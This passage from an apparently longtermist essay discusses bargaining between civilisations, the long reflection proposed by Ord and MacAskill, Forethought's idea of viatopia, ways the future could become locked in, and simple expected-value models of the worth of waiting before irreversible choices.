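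There might also be more than one bargain. Finnveden describes three agents who can each press a button. When *i* presses, *i* and *k* each lose $1 and *j* gains $3. When *j* presses, *j* and *k* each lose $1 and *i* gains $3. When *k* presses, *k* loses $1 and the others gain $1 each. If only *i* and *j* press, they gain $2 each and *k* loses $2, for a net gain of $2. If all three press, the net gain is $3, but that isn't enough to give *i* and *j* the $2 each that they can get without *k* and also leave *k* no worse off than if nobody had pressed. So *i* and *j* do better by cooperating at *k*'s expense. Civilisations could similarly form blocs, each with its own weighted sum, which would produce several shared standards instead of one.

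Agents may need to bargain even when their goals sound identical, because they can still be rivals if each wants the same thing for itself. Bostrom imagines a host whose members each have the goal "I want high reward". They would gain little if we built another superintelligence that wanted high reward for itself, and would rather we built one that wanted the existing members to get it.

Knowing about a bargain could still change what a civilisation wants, depending on how it reflects. If it believes in an objective morality, it might treat the agreement of many wise civilisations as evidence about what is morally true. That would be reasonable only if it could separate what they believed from what they had conceded to get a deal, since a compromise between joy and beauty is no evidence that both are good. A civilisation that wants to promote whatever is good (the good *de dicto*), and comes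 to believe that morality consists of cosmic norms, would have to follow those norms to get what it already wanted. Civilisations that want only joy would treat the agreement of others only as useful information about possible partners, however many agreed.

Learning more can destroy the correlations on which cooperation depends, so the joy-seekers would have a reason to commit themselves early, while their choice was still evidence about others. They could make the commitment last by building successors who wanted both joy and beauty for their own sake. If the beauty-seekers did the same, the two lines of descendants would share their final goals without anyone having been persuaded. Those descendants would go on making both joy and beauty even if they later learned that the universe was small and empty.

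## Keeping options open until more is known

A civilisation that builds successors who want both joy and beauty will find it hard to change its mind later. Some philosophers think humanity should put off such choices until it knows much more about what is worth wanting and how to get it. Their best-known proposal is the long reflection.

### Ten thousand years of debate

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. They then reflect on what they really want, and set about achieving it only after that. They needn't settle every question in ethics before acting. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson reprints in *long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on Overcoming Bias, Ord asks people to be confident about the broad shape of their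 aim before each step that could lock in a large part of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

MacAskill described the long reflection in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects. In one, he imagined ten billion people, far better informed than people today, debating what is valuable for 10,000 years before expanding to the stars. If humanity could last a billion years, that would be like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life on choosing a career. In the other, he suggested that the reflection could last perhaps a million years.

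MacAskill wanted people to commit in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more intelligence, more empathy and more knowledge of the world. He thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI system to find out what is right and then do it. AI systems could offer arguments or create new experiences for people to learn from, but people would make the judgements, perhaps gradually handing them over to AI systems.

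Ideally the debate would end in agreement. If it didn't, people could compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and much of the rest to pure bliss. MacAskill also considered dividing the universe equally at the start, which he thought might give each person a thousand galaxies to use or trade. He and Moorhouse now assume 20 billion reachable galaxies, which would give each person two. He doubted that equal division was best, because if there is one correct answer, many of the owners might miss it.

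Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people need to correct themselves before they can safely build very powerful technology, because they are easy to manipulate, care a great deal about status and overrate their own skill at philosophy. He considers these flaws a bigger problem than a shortage of time. In the discussion of the paper, Ord largely agrees and treats the correction as part of the reflection. He would like the reflection to last thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could take up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. He wouldn't give it a formal structure, since the moral progress of the last three thousand years came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society.

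Those three thousand years are also Ord's main reason for optimism. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), an extract from his book, he points to the decline of persecution over the centuries, though he counts the treatment of animals in the meat industry among the remaining injustices. But power, economic conditions and conformity may explain much of this progress, and they might not keep producing it for another ten thousand years.

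Ord and Dai still disagree about what humanity should do first. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers before reflecting at length. Dai believes that humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected its own flaws, because flawed people might go wrong while reflecting or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord concedes that a strict sequence is a simplification. Dai's worry about stopping too early is hard to answer, because judging when reflection has gone far enough takes the same skill that reflection is supposed to improve.

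### Viatopia

MacAskill generalises the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stopping place on the way to a near-best future that people could reach before knowing what that future would contain. The long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill compares a viatopia to educating a teenager who has no career in mind, and to climbing to higher ground to look around when lost.

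MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problem, then move on to the next. MacAskill thinks they would struggle if many enormous problems arrived at once, as he expects during the development of superintelligence. They would have no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

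Some of the things MacAskill would preserve are useful to a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He therefore adds conditions that affect how a society chooses its aims. The society should keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

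Stability conflicts to some extent with keeping options open, because an arrangement that is hard to overturn has already closed some of them. MacAskill accepts this in *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in will occur either way, people should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values. A reviewer in Prospect likewise favours protecting reason, reflection and empathy rather than any particular political, sexual or religious morality. But someone who believes that open debate leads souls astray would see this as a particular morality too, so the proposal can't be neutral towards people who reject reflection.

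Ord meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence. He thinks people could make do with narrower tools, such as theorem provers, until they knew that the risk of going further was low. MacAskill means viatopia to guide society through the transition to superintelligence, which he thinks is beginning now. He sets no date for leaving viatopia and doesn't specify who would make the final decisions.

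### What waiting is worth

Suppose a civilisation must choose once and for all between two uses of its resources. Option A is worth 1 for certain. Option B is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. B might be a new kind of experience that is either wonderful or worthless.

| Plan | If B is wonderful (0.2) | If B is empty (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
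| Choose B now | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Learn first, then choose | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |

By learning first, the civilisation could expect a value of 2.8, which is 0.8 more than the best it could expect by choosing now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless it loses more than 0.8/2.8, or about 29%, of that value.

Danger matters far more here than wasted resources, as in Bostrom's comparison of speed with safety. Waiting 10,000 years out of a billion would waste only 0.001% of the resources. But if waiting added a one in 30,000 chance of destruction each year, 10,000 years of it would use up the whole 29%. At one in 100,000 a year, the loss would be about 10%. This supports Ord's view that security should come first, provided that people can achieve it without giving up the options they want to keep.

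The civilisation also has to learn the truth. Suppose that reflection gives the right verdict on B with probability *q*, whichever verdict is right. The expected value of following it is then

0.2(10*q* + 1 − *q*) + 0.8*q* = 0.2 + 2.6*q*

At *q* = 0.9 this is 2.54, and waiting is still worthwhile if it loses less than 21% of the value. If *q* is below about 0.69, the civilisation should expect to do better by choosing B at once. People who trusted a process no better than a coin toss would get only 1.5, so reflection that makes them more confident without making them more accurate can do harm.

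### How a choice could last

Waiting would be worth much less if the civilisation could try B and switch to A if B disappointed. Until now people have been able to reverse most of their choices eventually, because rulers die, their successors want other things and outsiders invade. MacAskill expects this to change. In *What We Owe the Future* he compares society to hot glass, which can take many shapes before it sets (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022).

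Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a civilisation's course might become settled. MacAskill is interested in effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can escape, whereas a ruling group might be able to change its values but never want to.

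He describes several ways in which this could happen:

- Rulers could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and store copies of it in many places. They could then reload the original to check that later versions still had the same aims, as if a court could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.
- People who don't age could hold power indefinitely. A digital Stalin could have staffed his government and army with copies of himself.
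- Each generation could design the preferences of the next. Citizens designed to love their rulers would never rebel, and if moral progress depends on young people seeing things afresh, it might stop.
- People could edit their own minds, for instance by making themselves certain of a religion whatever evidence they later met.
- If star systems are easy to defend, the first groups to claim them could keep them for ever.

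Temporary control could also become permanent. A world government might secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the risk of losing power to keep falling from one stage to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per stage, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would be certain to lose power eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

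Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve complex values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a reply to Baumann, who found it hard to see how lock-in could happen soon, but it doesn't prove that it will. Even a machine that faithfully upheld a constitution would have to apply it to situations its writers had never imagined, and its interpretations might gradually move far from what they intended.

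MacAskill predicts that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, and that most of that reduction will come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, humanity may not be able to postpone its large choices by doing nothing, because somebody will probably make some of them anyway.

### Kinds of value nobody has noticed

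Sandberg gives a reason to think that ten thousand years might be far too short. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that value may have appeared in steps. The early universe was just plasma, but life may then have brought some value, conscious experience more, and creatures with a sense of justice still more. He sees no reason why the process should have stopped with us. We may be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest good because it has no idea that awareness is possible. In 100 million years, new kinds of minds may discover something more important than all the earlier kinds of value together.

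If resources go to waste evenly over a billion years, waiting 100 million years would waste 10% of them, which is still less than 29%. But Sandberg points out that some resources are already being lost. Stars are using up deuterium, most of which dates from the Big Bang, and in a few hundred billion years the expansion of space will put other clusters of galaxies out of reach. These losses are slow, but he thinks it is worth finding out whether there are faster ones.

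The slime, however, needed descendants with brains to discover awareness. If undiscovered values also require new kinds of mind, a civilisation that postponed all radical changes to its biology could reflect for 100 million years and miss them. It would have to experiment, preferably in small, reversible ways. Sandberg likes open-ended futures, and worries about any vision so perfect that everybody has to do the same thing.

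Carlsmith's example of a galaxy-sized descendant illustrates another difficulty. The new minds might insist that they had found something wonderful, and we might have no way to tell whether it was really valuable or they had just come to like it.

### The cost of preventing irreversible change

Hanson thinks the idea is crazy. Many small choices about work, family and technology push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing that for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks such control should be called "world government". People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever.

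Ord replies that this is a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, not ban all new technologies until the reflection is over. People could make even those radical choices once they had shown that the risk was low. In *The Precipice* he guesses that security needs only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

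This deals with the charge that the proposal would freeze society, but banning superintelligence everywhere for thousands of years still involves a great deal of control. As an invented example, suppose a global authority would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%, but had a 10% chance of becoming permanent and halving the value of the future. The expected value would be 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, with the authority and 0.95 without it. The reference entry *Long reflection* describes such trade-offs between reducing risk and keeping moral options open, which make it doubtful that security and reflection can be separate stages.

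In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker wonders why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Ord's version of the long reflection has no single end point, because people would approve or reject each irreversible step on its own merits. Deciding step by step makes a permanent veto less likely, but gives an impatient majority many more chances to approve something too early.

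### Rivals who do not wait

MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a civilisation that waits while it debates might find after the first century that nearly everything already has an owner.

In the example with options A and B, suppose that waiting lets a rival take some of the resources, while choosing now would keep it out. If the rival made nothing of value, waiting would be a mistake if the rival took more than 29% of the resources. If the rival chose option A, that threshold would rise to about 44%. Civilisations therefore lose less by letting others go first when their goals are more alike.

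A civilisation could try to claim resources without deciding how to use them. Its spacecraft could carry machines that guard a star system and await instructions. But Ord lists humanity's spread through the galaxy among the choices to delay. One reason to wait is that, as Sandberg notes, one side of an intergalactic civilisation might have to wait a billion years to hear what the other had found or agreed to, so the civilisation would need common standards before it set out. Another is that the machines would have to stay loyal throughout the debate, which requires the same technology that makes lock-in possible. Rivals could also agree beforehand on how to divide space, then take their time deciding how to use their shares.

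### If people refuse the answer

Even if reflection shows that B is wonderful, people might choose A because they are attached to it. If they accept B with probability *a* when it turns out to be worth 10, learning first has an expected value of 1 + 1.8*a*. If *a* is one half, this is 1.9, slightly less than the expected value of gambling on B today.

That comparison understates the value of waiting, though. People who would refuse B even after learning that it was wonderful would be unlikely to gamble on it now. They would choose A, worth 1, and waiting can only improve on that, leaving aside any losses from delay. The possibility that people would refuse B is therefore a reason to expect less from reflection, but seldom a reason to hurry. How much less depends on whether most people, some people or nobody aims at the good, and MacAskill treats these cases separately.

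Lukas Gloor makes a stronger objection on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, he argues that leaving the choice to wise descendants helps when modest, careful altruists end up in control, which is when help is least needed, because they will avoid most terrible futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from accidents and struggles that leave compassionate people without control, and keeping humanity alive keeps those outcomes possible too. Gloor accepts that option value still counts for something, partly because our descendants may discover crucial considerations about suffering that we have missed.

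### Commitments that can't wait

Learning can also destroy opportunities. For example, two factions might be about to explore different regions of space, one with 100 galaxies and one with none, without knowing which is which. Each faction would be 90% as satisfied with 50 galaxies as with 100. If they make a binding promise to share before they look, each gets 90% of the value of having all 100. If they look first, the lucky faction has no selfish reason to share, so each faction's expected value is 50%. The same may be true of the commitments that support evidential cooperation, since a civilisation that learns too much about the others can no longer treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

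A civilisation that wants to keep its options open could still make promises of this sort if it kept them narrow. The factions have to agree on who gets which galaxies, but they can leave open what anyone will do there. Even a narrow promise is a small lock-in, because it works only if nobody can take it back after learning something new. A civilisation would have to decide which promises to make before doing the reflection that might show they were foolish.

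### Knowing which options to keep

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being ignorant about an act's distant effects. Helping a stranger across the road may change whom she meets and which children are eventually born, but we have no more reason to expect a tyrant among them than a saint, so we can reasonably ignore those effects. Greaves thinks other cases are harder, because there may be strong reasons to expect good effects and strong reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them.

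Most decisions about keeping options open are among the harder cases. Faster science gives a civilisation more possibilities but also more weapons. A single government may prevent wars that would end the reflection, but it could also end the reflection itself. MacAskill's predictability condition is difficult to meet for the same reason. Nobody in 1787 could have planned for a race to superintelligence, but he suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the far future if the United States wins that race and its institutions then preserve liberal ideas.

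One can reply that cluelessness applies at least as much to choosing now, and that we can easily identify some ways of losing options. Extinction would end every human plan, and an immortal dictator would end most of them. This supports a short list of things to avoid much better than a detailed plan for ten thousand years. It also doesn't make waiting the cautious default in every case, since stopping everybody from settling space would itself be one of the largest interventions in history.

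### Whether convergence matters to waiting

Someone with power today will judge the proposal partly by how likely she thinks convergence is. Suppose she could choose B now, for an expected 2, or let others decide after reflection. If they reach the values that she would reach, she gets 2.8. If they don't, and she places no value on what they make, she gets 0. She should wait only if the chance of agreement is above 2/2.8, or about 71%. If what they choose under different values would still be worth 1 to her, a chance of about 56% is enough.

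If convergence is likely, it matters little who does the reflecting, and the main task is to keep some reflecting civilisation alive and free to act on its conclusions. Even a powerful faction would then lose little by giving up control, provided its successors reflect.

If convergence is unlikely, waiting can still help people discover what they themselves want, but debate won't settle how to divide the galaxies. Suppose two factions with incompatible values agree in advance to take half each. Each can expect a value of 1.4 if it learns before using its share and 1 if it doesn't, so learning still adds 40%. Without such an agreement, each may fear that the other will take everything. MacAskill's proposal to divide the universe first and trade afterwards then looks better than it did when he hoped for one correct answer.

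Reflection might also leave everyone's final goals unchanged and improve only their knowledge of how to reach them. A and B could then be two ways of reaching the same goal, such as using energy now or sleeping until the universe is colder. The calculation is the same, but the delay can be shorter and needs much less control over how people live. Physicists can check each other's results without agreeing about ethics, and people seldom refuse a better way to get what they already want. But better methods would also help a tyrant, so anyone who distrusts the goals of those in power would want those goals to improve first.
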